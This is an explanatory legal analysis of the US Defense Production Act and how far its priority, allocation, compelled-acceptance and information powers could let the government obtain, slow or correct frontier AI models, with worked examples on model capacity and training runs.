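# The Defense Production Act as a source of US government power over AI developers

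## The Defense Production Act and what it would mean to correct an AI model

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The government can use it to put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, decide who gets scarce goods, pay for new production capacity and demand information from businesses. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done more than fifty times. Administrations have used them for bombers, vaccines and natural gas.

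Two administrations have also used or threatened to use the Act on companies that build artificial intelligence. In October 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require developers to report on the training of their most capable models. In February 2026 the Department of Defense threatened to use it to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supply its model without the company's limits on use. Both episodes raise a question that Congress had no reason to consider in 1950, which is whether the Act lets the government correct a model it distrusts or only obtain one it wants.

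### Seven titles, of which three remain

The drafters of the Act modeled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had given the executive broad control of industry during the Second World War. Much of that control lapsed after 1945. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, the Truman administration wanted it back, and Congress passed the Act that September. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, lists the powers that the seven original titles gave the president. He could prioritize defense production, requisition materials and property, expand productive capacity, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate credit.

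In 1953, less than three years after the Act passed, Congress let four of its seven titles expire: requisition (Title II), wage and price control (Title IV), the settlement of labor disputes (Title V) and credit control (Title VI). It formally repealed them in 2009. The House and Senate banking committees are still in charge of the Act, a relic of its original scope. For AI, the loss of Title II matters most. Requisition makes the government the owner of what it takes, so it may take the thing apart, lock it away or rebuild it. Under the surviving titles, a president has to work through a company that still owns its product.

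Title I, on priorities and allocations, contains the powers of compulsion. Its central provision is section 101, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023). The president may require companies to put contracts he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of their other work. He may require "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept such contracts, and "person" includes a corporation. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities. The priority power does not cover employment contracts.

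Under Title III, the government offers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase so that companies will build capacity that the market alone would not pay for. In October 2026, the US Department of Energy announced up to $150 million of Title III funding for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, most of it for the pandemic, and the Department of Defense asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone.

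An agency that lends or buys under Title III may also provide for modifying a private plant and its production processes. Because this power is tied to the financing, it gives the government little leverage over a developer that does not want the money.

Title VII contains the remaining provisions, including definitions, voluntary agreements between companies, a reserve of business executives whom the government can call up in an emergency, and the review of foreign takeovers. It also contains section 705, which lets the government demand reports, records and testimony. Biden's 2023 order relied on that section.

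### What counts as national defense

Every major power in the Act depends on a link to "national defense", so the definition of that phrase determines how far the Act reaches. The 1950 definition was based on which part of the government was acting, and covered the operations and activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned" with defense.

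The Act now defines "national defense" by type of program. The term covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster statute, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

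Congress widened the definition in stages. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, it added construction, stockpiling and military aid to foreign nations in 1953, space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and infrastructure aid abroad in 2009. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would widen the definition again, with an emphasis on public health.

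Use of the Act has widened too. Neenan and Nicastro cite a count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of at least 73 uses of Title I against COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the president formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that an "ever-expanding definition" has turned a tool of wartime mobilization into one for subsidizing favored industries. This has force as a complaint about policy, but less as a complaint about presidents overstepping the text, at least for oil, since Congress itself wrote energy production into the definition.

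Neither AI nor software appears in the Act's definition of national defense, but an administration would hardly need either term to apply the definition to AI. A model that the armed forces use is part of a military program. The Act defines critical infrastructure to include systems "whether physical or cyber-based", so protecting it includes defending power grids and banks against AI-assisted hacking. "Critical technology" includes any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense, and "services" includes any effort needed to develop, deliver or use an item that employs such a technology. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that the Act does not cover its product at all. It would have a better argument about what the Act allows the government to do, because a broad definition of national defense gives the government more occasions to use the Act's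 powers but no new powers.

### How the powers reach the departments

The Act gives its powers to the president, and the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates them to federal departments. In *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), the law firm Covington calls the order the government's "longstanding operating manual" for the Act.

Suppose the Department of Defense wants a language model to sift intelligence reports. Under section 202 of the order, the Secretary of Defense, who decides for military programs, must first determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Energy decides for energy programs and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others.

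Section 201 then divides the Title I powers among departments by type of resource. Food goes to the Department of Agriculture, energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transportation to Transportation and water to Defense. Commerce gets "all other materials, services, and facilities", which by default includes AI models. But Commerce may let other agencies place priority orders, and it has done so for Defense. Defense says it puts a priority rating in virtually all its eligible contracts for items under Commerce's authority. So Defense can ordinarily use the priority power against an AI developer without a new decision from the president or Commerce.

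The 2012 order delegates powers under the other titles more loosely. Any agency that buys for the national defense, including the CIA and NASA, may offer Title III incentives. Departments with Title I or Title III powers may also issue subpoenas under section 705, but only after an official defines the inquiry's scope and purpose. A president can change these delegations at will. *Executive Order No. 14391. Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) did so in March 2026, but only to let the Energy Department share a special power over energy supplies with the Commerce Department. The 2012 order also disclaims any intention to create rights that a company could enforce against the government, so its internal procedures give little protection to a developer that receives a government order.

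### Models, weights and the people who can change them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer produces it in a training run, a computation that can occupy many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The model makes predictions about an enormous body of data, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The trained weights form a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further.

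Developers limit the use of their models partly by contract and partly by training. Usage restrictions are contract terms that forbid customers certain uses, such as tracking individuals without a warrant. They don't change the model, which may still be able to do what the contract forbids. Trained-in safeguards are part of the model's behavior. For example, a model trained to refuse to help someone culture a dangerous pathogen tends to refuse regardless of who asks or what the contract permits. A lawyer can quickly delete a usage restriction, but to remove a trained-in safeguard, engineers have to retrain the model and then test it to find out what else they have changed.

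Few people at a developer can correct a model by training it further, because this takes access to the weights, the training code and a large amount of computing power. They collect examples of the behavior they want, continue the training, check the result and deploy the new version. Other staff can change what surrounds the model, such as the instructions it receives before each conversation or the filters that block certain requests and answers. Customers, including government departments, usually have no access to the weights. They send requests to a server and get replies. Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then alter a copy, and copies already downloaded can't be recalled.

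### Correction and supply

A correction right is an enforceable power to inspect, stop or change a model when its developer objects. Inspecting a model means running one's own tests on it, going through its training records or studying its weights; reading the developer's report on it is a weaker substitute. Stopping a model means halting its training run or withdrawing the finished model from everyone who uses it. Changing a model means having its weights retrained, or the filters around it rebuilt, to the government's requirements. An agency might hold only one of these powers, and could then find a fault that it had no power to fix. The right matters only when the developer objects, because a willing developer will do all of this on request, without a statute.

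A supply claim is an enforceable power to be provided with a product or service. Title I developed around such claims, with industries like steel in mind. Suppose the army needs armor plate and a steel mill has a long queue of orders from carmakers. A priority order moves the army's plate to the front of the queue. If the mill's steel cracks in cold weather, the army gets the defective steel sooner. The army would need a different power, such as an owner or a safety regulator has, to shut down the furnace or change the recipe for everything the mill sells.

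The distinction is not always clear. If a buyer orders steel of a particular grade and the mill can make it, an order to supply that steel also determines what the mill makes, at least for that batch. The steel it sells to carmakers does not change. An AI developer could likewise build a separate version of a model for one customer, and whether the Act can force it to do so is among the hardest questions raised by the 2026 threat. Even if it can, the government would change only its own copy, not the model everyone else uses.

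Congress's findings at the start of the Act mostly concern supply. They cover the ability of domestic industry "to supply materials and services for the national defense", and the diversion of materials and facilities from ordinary use when defense needs cannot otherwise be met in time. None of them addresses products that are dangerous in themselves. Findings do not limit the operative sections, which are worded more broadly, but they indicate which problem Congress thought it was solving.

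Whichever kind of power the government claims, its order binds the company, and only the company's staff can carry it out. Engineers have to start the training run, load the new weights or switch off the servers, and the government cannot use the priority power to keep an engineer in the job because that power excludes contracts of employment. A steel mill also depends on its workers, but the army can test a steel plate on delivery. A department that receives a retrained model would find it much harder to tell whether the staff made the change it ordered, and what else changed along with it.

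## Priority orders: putting government work ahead of other customers

The priority power comes from the first half of section 101(a) of the Act, which also lets the president require a company to accept a defense contract it is capable of performing. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (2018) allows this "for the purpose of assuring such priority". Lawyers dispute whether the power to require acceptance covers work the company has never done.

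The statute doesn't specify procedural details, such as how long a company has to respond to a priority order or what happens when two orders conflict. The Commerce Department sets these in a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700), which it issued in 1984 and has revised several times. *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, shows further changes in July 2026. The procedure described below is as of May 2025.

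### Placing a rated order

An order with a priority rating, called a rated order, must support an approved program, which is one for which the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has made the required written finding. There were 50 approved programs in March 2025, according to *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 review by GAO, Congress's auditor.

Commerce lets five agencies place rated orders for resources under its authority: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the rest of the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the system, says on its *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)* page that Commerce can also authorize others case by case, including foreign governments, private companies and critical infrastructure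 operators. A power company that urgently wanted an AI model to look for flaws in its control software could therefore apply to go ahead of the developer's other customers, if one of the three secretaries first made the required finding.

Priority orders are rated either DO or DX. A DO order takes preference over unrated orders, and a DX order takes preference over both. According to training slides from the defense contractor General Dynamics Mission Systems, DX is reserved for programs of the highest urgency, which the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive that takes preference over all rated orders. A symbol after the letters identifies the program but doesn't affect priority. For example, DO-A1 marks an order for military aircraft, and DO-A7 marks one for military electronics and communications equipment.

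A rated order must contain four things:

- the rating and program symbol
- a required delivery date or dates
- the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders
- a statement that the supplier has to follow the regulation

"Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates. Requiring a delivery date is slightly awkward for AI, because a customer usually buys access to a model over a period. But the regulation allows contracts that supply something from time to time. The main contract can leave the dates open, and each purchase order under it needs its own date and counts as rated from the day the supplier receives it. A department could use that arrangement for model access, or order a fixed amount of capacity for each day of a stated period.

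An agency can also add a rating to a contract it already has. During the pandemic, the Department of Health and Human Services did this with an order for respirator masks, and the company had to fill that order ahead of unrated ones. A department already using an AI model under an ordinary contract could do the same if growing demand began to make its service worse.

### When a supplier must refuse, and when it may

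The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must answer in writing and give reasons if it refuses. Orders for emergency preparedness can set a shorter limit, as little as six hours after a disaster has struck or twelve hours when one is imminent. A supplier that accepts an order and later finds it will be late must notify the customer immediately and give a new date.

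A supplier must normally accept a rated order, and may not charge more for it than for comparable unrated orders or impose different terms. In the preamble to its *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that firms need not cut prices or give rated orders "more favorable terms than comparable unrated orders". A preamble has less legal weight than the regulation, but this one is good evidence of how Commerce understands its system.

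A supplier must refuse a rated order for a date it cannot meet, but it has to offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not refuse just because it has promised the capacity to unrated customers. It must also refuse a DO order that would interfere with DO or DX orders it has already accepted, and a DX order that would interfere with DX orders it has already accepted.

Section 700.13(c) lists five grounds on which a supplier may choose to refuse an order. Two would seldom help an AI developer. One applies when a buyer other than the US government makes the item itself, and the other when filling the order would violate another Commerce order or regulation under the Act. The remaining three could matter a good deal.

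A supplier may refuse an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A guide for contractors from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, likewise limits the duty to accept orders to what the business normally sells. So a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers but has never sold a copy of the weights could refuse an order for them.

A developer may also refuse a rated order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A model that only the developer's own staff use would seem to qualify. If the developer has sold some access to outsiders, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in those two years, whichever is greater. A small commercial trial could therefore expose an unreleased model to rated orders, though only on a similar scale.

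The third ground applies when the buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The phrase most obviously covers terms such as prices and payment deadlines, but a usage restriction that appears in every customer's contract is arguably a regularly established term too. The argument would be weaker for a developer that had waived the restriction for some customers, since a supplier can use these grounds only if it does not discriminate among customers.

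However, Commerce can override any of the five grounds for refusal in a particular case, because each applies only if Commerce does not direct otherwise. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, add that the right to refuse comes from the regulation, not the Act. They think it does not limit the president's own power to require acceptance by executive order.

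### Passing the rating to suppliers

A company with a rated order must place rated orders for the goods and services it needs to fill that order, normally using the same rating. In the regulation's example, a manufacturer with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must buy the semiconductors for it under a DO-A3 rating. The chip supplier then does the same with its own suppliers. A company may leave the rating off an order below $125,000 if it can get timely delivery without it.

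An AI developer's most important supplier may be a cloud company. If the developer had to rent more servers to fill a rated order, it would place its own rated order for them, and the cloud company would have to put that order ahead of unrated ones. But without specific permission, a company cannot use a rating to expand its plant or buy production equipment, which probably rules out a new data center and may rule out chips for an existing one. It also cannot use a rating to order more than it needs or to get delivery sooner than it needs.

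Members of a defense industry association told GAO that ratings sometimes fail to reach the lower tiers of a supply chain, partly because vendors don't know they have to pass them on. A rating also gives a buyer little advantage when competing buyers have one too. During the pandemic, more than ten companies with rated orders were trying to buy the same fabric for masks and ventilators at once, and officials from several agencies had to start meeting to discuss the effects on suppliers. Ratings for scarce AI chips could run into the same problem.

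When accepted orders of the same priority level conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier required delivery date. If the dates are the same, it first fills the one it received earlier. A supplier that still cannot resolve the conflict asks the government for help, which the regulation calls special priorities assistance.

### A hypothetical order for model capacity

Suppose a developer can serve 1,000 units of model capacity a day and has sold 950 of them, all under unrated contracts. The Department of Defense places a DO-rated order for 200 units a day, starting June 1. The developer has 50 units free, so it is 150 short.

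The developer cannot refuse on the ground that it has already sold the capacity. If it has no other way to meet the date, it must take the 150 units from its other customers, leaving them with 800 of their 950. The regulation does not specify which unrated customers should lose capacity. The developer could cut all of them by about 16 percent, or suspend a few and leave the rest alone.

The developer has to disrupt its customers only if it cannot meet the date otherwise. If it can rent another 150 units from a cloud company by June 1, its own customers keep everything they bought, although some of the cloud company's customers may lose capacity instead. The developer could also move servers from research or a training run.

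If 850 of the 950 committed units were already under DO orders, a new DO order could not displace them. The developer could then supply only 150 units, made up of the 50 that are free and the 100 committed to unrated orders. It would have to refuse the order for June 1 and offer the earliest date when it could supply all 200. It could still fill a DX order for 200 by taking the last 50 units from the DO customers.

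### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Under section 103 of the Act, willfully refusing to perform a rated order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set the fine in 1950, and in November 2024 FEMA proposed raising it to $100,000 because the old figure probably no longer deterred anyone. Neither fine would trouble a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but a criminal conviction would, especially if prosecutors charged individual executives.

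A developer that complies with an order may have to break its contracts with other customers. In the hypothetical case, the customers who lose 150 units a day might well sue. Section 707 of the Act protects the developer from damages or penalties for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This removes one of the better reasons a company might have for resisting, but the customers lose both their service and their claim against the developer. The protection covers only the results of compliance, so a developer that cut off 300 units when 150 would have been enough could have trouble defending its decision to cut the other 150.

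### How often the government uses ratings

Rated orders are routine. GAO found that five departments placed more than 2.5 million of them in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, about 360,000 a year. Defense placed 84 percent of the orders, Energy placed 412,204, Homeland Security 1,536, Health and Human Services 82, and Commerce 13. All but four of Energy's orders were for missile programs at its nuclear weapons agency.

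The total is approximate because the Department of Defense gave GAO a rough estimate based on the number of prime contracts it awarded. It is also a poor measure of how often government orders delay other customers, because Defense rates its contracts whether or not anyone else wants the goods. Many of these ratings may never have delayed another customer. Agencies can generally count the ratings they place, but FEMA officials told GAO that they cannot see whether a company had to rearrange its unrated orders as a result.

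There is less public evidence about software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that the government regularly uses the priority power for defense procurement, "including software and IT services", but he gives no example of a contract. GAO's examples are physical goods such as aircraft, ships and masks. Bullock and colleagues cite a proposal by James Baker, a former military appeals judge, that the government could use the power to get priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. Defense rates its contracts so routinely that some of its software contracts very likely carry a rating. It is much harder to establish whether a cloud or AI company has ever had to turn away another customer because of one.

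### What a rated order obtains from a model

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes the priority power as "queue-jumping". Applied to an AI developer, it gives the government the same model that other customers use, through the same interface, but ahead of them. This could be valuable in an emergency, when demand for a capable model might far exceed the servers available to run it. A department with a rated order would still have its capacity while other customers waited.

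A rated order gives the government no control over the model itself. Officials get no more access to its weights or training records than any other customer does. The safeguards trained into the model stay in place, and the developer still decides what to train next and how.

A department also could not easily use an accepted order to make changes later. It can make a minor design change before production starts, but an amendment that significantly alters the supplier's production or delivery schedule counts as a new rated order, which the supplier may accept or reject under the usual rules. A request to retrain the model would probably alter the schedule that much, and the developer could then argue that the retrained model was an item it did not supply.

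A rated order could make a model harder to correct if the developer finds a dangerous fault after accepting the order. The developer may want to withdraw the model while its engineers repair it, but it would still have a legal duty to deliver on the agreed dates. A sensible department would presumably agree to a delay or cancel the rating, but one that wanted the faulty model badly enough could use the priority power to help it insist on delivery.

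## Allocation and forced acceptance of contracts

A rated order gives the government priority over a company's other customers. Section 101(a) also contains two stronger powers. The allocation power lets the president decide who gets a scarce good or service, even when none of the buyers is connected to the government. Compelled acceptance lets him make a company take a contract it has turned down. The two powers have different wording and limits, though commentators often treat them as one because they appear in the same sentence of the Act.

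### The wording of the allocation power

A single clause in the U.S. Code lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such ..." as he thinks the national defense requires. "Manner" covers the method, such as quotas or a permit for each shipment, and "extent" covers the amount, which could be the entire supply. "Conditions" matters most for AI, because it suggests that the president may attach requirements to whatever a company receives.

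Until 1991, the Act's allocation clause covered only materials and facilities. The addition of "services" made it easier for the government to argue that it can allocate time on a cloud company's servers.

James Baker, the former military appeals judge, has written the most detailed analysis of these powers. Baker (2020), in *From Shortages to Stockpiles*, calls the allocation language "broad, if not breathtaking". Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, adds that this breadth may have made presidents hesitant to use it. Almost no past practice shows what "conditions" means. An ambitious agency could read the word as permission to demand nearly anything from a company that needs the allocated goods. A more cautious reading would tie the conditions to the distribution itself, so that the government could specify what a factory may use its copper for but could not redesign its products.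 The cautious reading fits the grammar better, since the president imposes the conditions when allocating something.

### When the president must make a finding

Section 101(b) limits the government's power over civilian markets. The government may not use section 101 to control "the general distribution of any material" among civilian buyers unless the president first finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Congress gave the provision this purpose in June 1953, as the Korean War was ending, because it wanted to keep the powers for defense production but largely give them up for the civilian economy.

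Summaries of the Act often state this rule imprecisely. The Congressional Research Service writes that the president may not use Title I at all without the finding. If that were right, the Department of Defense would need a finding for each of the roughly 300,000 rated orders that Baker says it places every year. Baker's 2021 paper makes a smaller error by describing the finding as a limit on allocation, when the text refers to "the powers granted in this section", which include priority orders and compelled acceptance. The effect on the market determines whether a finding is required. The government would control the general distribution of chips if it told every chipmaker which civilian buyers it may serve, but not if it reserved a tenth of one chipmaker's output for the Air Force.

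The allocation power covers materials, services and facilities, but section 101(b) mentions only "material." The neighboring provision on energy, section 101(c), restricts control over all three. Congress rewrote that provision in 1991, in the same law that added services to the allocation power, but left section 101(b) as it was. Read literally, section 101(b) requires the president to make a finding before rationing AI chips among civilian buyers, but not before rationing cloud computing. The government would be unwise to rely too heavily on this reading, because the Act's definition of materials includes some services that go with a product, and a judge might doubt that Congress meant to protect buyers of copper but not buyers of computing.

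Presidents have made the finding easily. In March 2020, President Trump made it for all the health and medical resources needed against COVID-19 in one sentence, with no figures for supply or demand. President Biden made it in May 2022 for the ingredients of infant formula, after a recall at a single Michigan factory caused a national shortage. A president who wanted to ration AI chips could quickly write a similar finding.

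### Set-asides, directives and allotments

Congress told agencies in 2009 to publish standards for using these powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the Commerce Department's current approach to allocation in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The version in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, the relevant part of the online regulations as of July 2026, provides for three types of order:

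- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. A chip company might have to hold back 10 percent of next quarter's processors.
- A directive makes a company do something or refrain from doing it. The regulation's examples include stopping or reducing production of an item, and diverting a facility from one purpose to another.
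- An allotment fixes the maximum quantity that may go to a specific defense-related use, such as 5,000 processors for a missile-warning program.

Commerce may use allocation only as a last resort, when priority orders cannot secure enough supply or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to ordinary business. It may not ration at the retail level. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Before allocating, it must draw up a plan that estimates the effect on civilian buyers. If an allocation would control the general distribution of a material, the president must personally approve the Secretary of Commerce's written finding.

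A company that receives an allocation order has less room to refuse than one that receives a rated order, because the allocation rules list no optional grounds for rejection. If the company cannot comply in full, it must tell Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can. Every allocation order must have start and end dates, though Commerce can change them.

These rules would restrain a Commerce official who wanted to single out one AI developer. They would restrain a president less, because he could have Commerce amend them or argue that they do not limit his own orders.

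### Whether a company must make something new

The Act lets the president force a defense contract on any company he finds capable of performing it, but Baker raises two doubts about the scope of this power.

One doubt is whether the government can use the Act to impose a new contract at all. The Act gives priority to performance "under contracts or orders", and "under" may imply that a contract already exists. Baker concedes that the later reference to "acceptance" suggests otherwise, unless it means accepting new orders within an existing contract. The doubt is fairly weak, because a company that has signed a contract has little left to accept, and Commerce's regulation plainly provides for suppliers to take new rated orders.

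It is less clear whether the government can make a company supply something it does not ordinarily make. According to Baker, statements on the FEMA and Department of Homeland Security websites seem to support the broad view that it can, although FEMA's guide for contractors supports the narrower view that it cannot. The best argument for the broad view is the Act's use of the word "capable". Congress could have limited the power to companies that already sell the item, but instead applied it to companies the president finds capable of doing the work. The Act itself does not contain Commerce's exemption for items a company does not supply.

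The narrower view rests on the statute's wording, which lets the president require acceptance of contracts "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On this reading, Congress only wanted to stop suppliers from avoiding a priority order by declining it. The power would not extend to ordering ventilators from a carmaker that has never built them, because the carmaker has no other ventilator orders for the government's to take priority over. Title III gives this view some support, since Congress would have little need to offer loans and purchase commitments for new production if the president could order companies to start it.

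But the priority in section 101 is over "any other contract or order", not just over orders for the same product. A carmaker told to build ventilators before it builds more cars would be giving the government's work that kind of priority. On the text alone, the broad view is probably a little stronger. Baker thinks the words can be read either way, and that if Congress meant to cover unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein concludes that the text does not cover them.

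A court would also have to consider who is liable when a company is made to produce something unfamiliar and the product is faulty. Section 707 protects a company from claims by customers whose orders it fails to fill because it complied with the Act, but in Baker's reading it does not cover tort claims, such as a suit by a patient injured by a faulty ventilator. Some companies held back from making ventilators in 2020 until Congress passed explicit protection. A judge might reasonably hesitate to conclude that Congress meant to force a company into a new line of work and leave it exposed to such suits.

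Even if the narrower view prevailed, the parties could still argue over what counts as the same product. Baker asks whether a company that makes masks for carpenters and painters already supplies "masks", or whether a medical mask is something new. An AI developer that sells access to a general model could have the same argument over a version trained on classified documents.

### From Korean War metals to pandemic masks

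During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration steel, petroleum, aluminum and copper, so that defense producers got what they needed before factories that made cars and household goods. President Truman said in 1952 that the Act let him "accept curtailment in civilian production where necessary to meet defense requirements" (quoted in Schadlow, *Rebooting Defense Production Act*).

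After that, the government largely stopped using the power. The only ongoing use Baker found before the pandemic was designating commercial aircraft in advance for the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the military can call on in an emergency. The government directed energy sales to California during the 2000–2001 electricity crisis, but Baker attributes that to the separate energy provision in section 101(c).

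The best-known attempt to force a company to accept contracts under the Act came during the pandemic. On March 27, 2020, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Secretary of Health and Human Services to use "any and all authority available under the Act" to make General Motors, which did not ordinarily make ventilators, accept, perform and prioritize contracts for them. Defense One's *Where Does the Defense Production Act Go from Here?* (2020) describes this kind of action as directing specific companies to produce equipment. But in the memorandum Trump instructed the Secretary rather than General Motors, and left him to decide the number of ventilators.

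On April 8 the department announced a contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. The department described it as a contract under the Act, but General Motors said it had already committed to the work with Ventec, a ventilator maker. Baker concludes that the government did not in the end use the Act to require production. General Motors never publicly contested the memorandum, so no court had to decide whether a carmaker must build medical devices. The episode is therefore poor evidence for the broad view of compelled acceptance, although it suggests that a president can get a lot done by invoking the power.

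FEMA's limits on medical exports went further legally. In April 2020, relying on section 101 and the president's finding under section 101(b), FEMA barred companies from exporting five types of protective equipment without its explicit approval. In August it extended the order and revised the list to surgical N95 respirators, surgical masks, nitrile gloves and certain surgical gowns, according to the American Hospital Association's *FEMA extends and modifies scarce PPE allocation order*. FEMA could keep these items for American use when someone tried to export them. A further extension, published in the Federal Register (2020) on December 31, was to last until June 30, 2021. By then FEMA also expected a shortage of syringes and needles.

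Baker wrote in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have allocated anything since the Korean War, apart from the aircraft. Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the power had not been used since the end of the Cold War. Both claims are hard to reconcile with FEMA's rule, which repeatedly refers to an "allocation order". FEMA used the same description in its *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System (EMPAS)* (2021), and Webster, in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, counts the allocation of medical supplies among FEMA's "novel applications" of the Act. Bullock and colleagues cite a government report on calendar year 2019, before FEMA's order existed.

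The order was still much narrower than Korean War rationing. It stopped goods from leaving the country but did not allocate them among American hospitals. According to Baker, the government mostly did that indirectly, by using priority orders to fill the national stockpile and then distributing supplies from it to states and private recipients.

A finding under section 101(b) also does not guarantee an allocation order. In April 2020 President Trump made the finding for meat and poultry and delegated the Title I powers to the Secretary of Agriculture. By June, Baker saw no sign that the Secretary had used the allocation power.

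None of this produced much guidance from the courts. In April 2021, a year after the General Motors memorandum and FEMA's first order, Baker noted "a surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside the review of foreign takeovers. Most of the leading cases dated from the 1950s.

### Chips, data centers and cloud capacity

AI chips most resemble the metals allocated during the Korean War. They are physical products, a few companies supply most of them, and buyers compete for them. The government could order a set-aside for defense programs without a finding under section 101(b), as long as it left the rest of the market uncontrolled. It would need that finding to divide the whole American supply among civilian buyers.

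Bullock and colleagues describe a more ambitious use, in which Commerce would allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. A developer might have to accept outside testing, for example, before it could get chips for its next model. The government would then be using the Act's phrase "upon such conditions" to regulate AI, and this version of allocation comes closest to a correction right. Bullock and colleagues call it "unprecedentedly aggressive" and think it unlikely. It would also depend on the ambitious reading of "conditions", and it would work only on developers that still needed chips, since one that already had a large cluster could carry on without the government's permission.

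A data center is a facility, so a directive could divert part of it to defense work while its owner kept title. But allocation cannot create capacity, which may be limited by a shortage of electricity or equipment. IFP, a think tank, has proposed using the ordinary priority power to get gas turbines and other equipment for AI data centers sooner. Baker suggests that the government might use section 101(c) to route energy to server farms in an emergency.

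The government may not need to allocate cloud capacity. It could repeat the stockpile workaround by buying computing time under rated orders for an approved program and passing it on to the laboratories or agencies the program supports. If it wanted more control, it could order cloud companies to set aside a share of their servers.

Compelled acceptance would matter most with a company that refused to deal with the military. Suppose a cloud company rents servers to businesses but has a policy against defense work. The government could probably make it accept a contract for the same servers on the same terms, because the company already offers that service. If the contract required a secure site for classified data, which the company had never run, the company could argue that this was a new service. The government would reply that a company able to run fifty ordinary data centers could run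 a secure one. The Act does not settle which side would be right.

### Hypothetical: a training run that loses part of its cluster

Suppose a developer begins a training run that would take 90 days on its own cluster. On the first day, Commerce issues a directive that diverts 40 percent of the cluster to defense work. If training speed is proportional to capacity, the run will take 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 days on the remaining 60 percent.

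The delay depends on how long the directive lasts. If it ended after 60 days, the developer would have done 36 days' worth of training and could do the remaining 54 at full speed, so the run would take 114 days in total. The actual time would differ somewhat, because engineers might lose several days rearranging the model across fewer machines, and the developer might make up some of the loss by renting chips elsewhere.

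Commerce would probably not need a finding under section 101(b), because a developer's private cluster is not in general distribution. Its own regulation would be a greater obstacle, because Commerce would have to explain why priority orders for cloud computing were not enough and why one developer should bear the whole burden when others also had clusters.

The directive slows the run but does not forbid it. The developer keeps its data, training method and weights, and gets the same model on day 150 instead of day 90. The extra 60 days might give officials time to prepare for the model, but the directive would not entitle them to examine it. Diverting 90 percent of the developer's computing power would stretch the run to 900 days, and the developer would surely argue that Commerce was using allocation to halt the run rather than to obtain computing power.

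## Compelled information and the 2023 order on frontier training runs

Officials would use section 705 of the Act to find out what a training run is producing. President Biden used that section in October 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and their safety tests.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, make a company keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Officials could inspect a data center as well as request documents about it.

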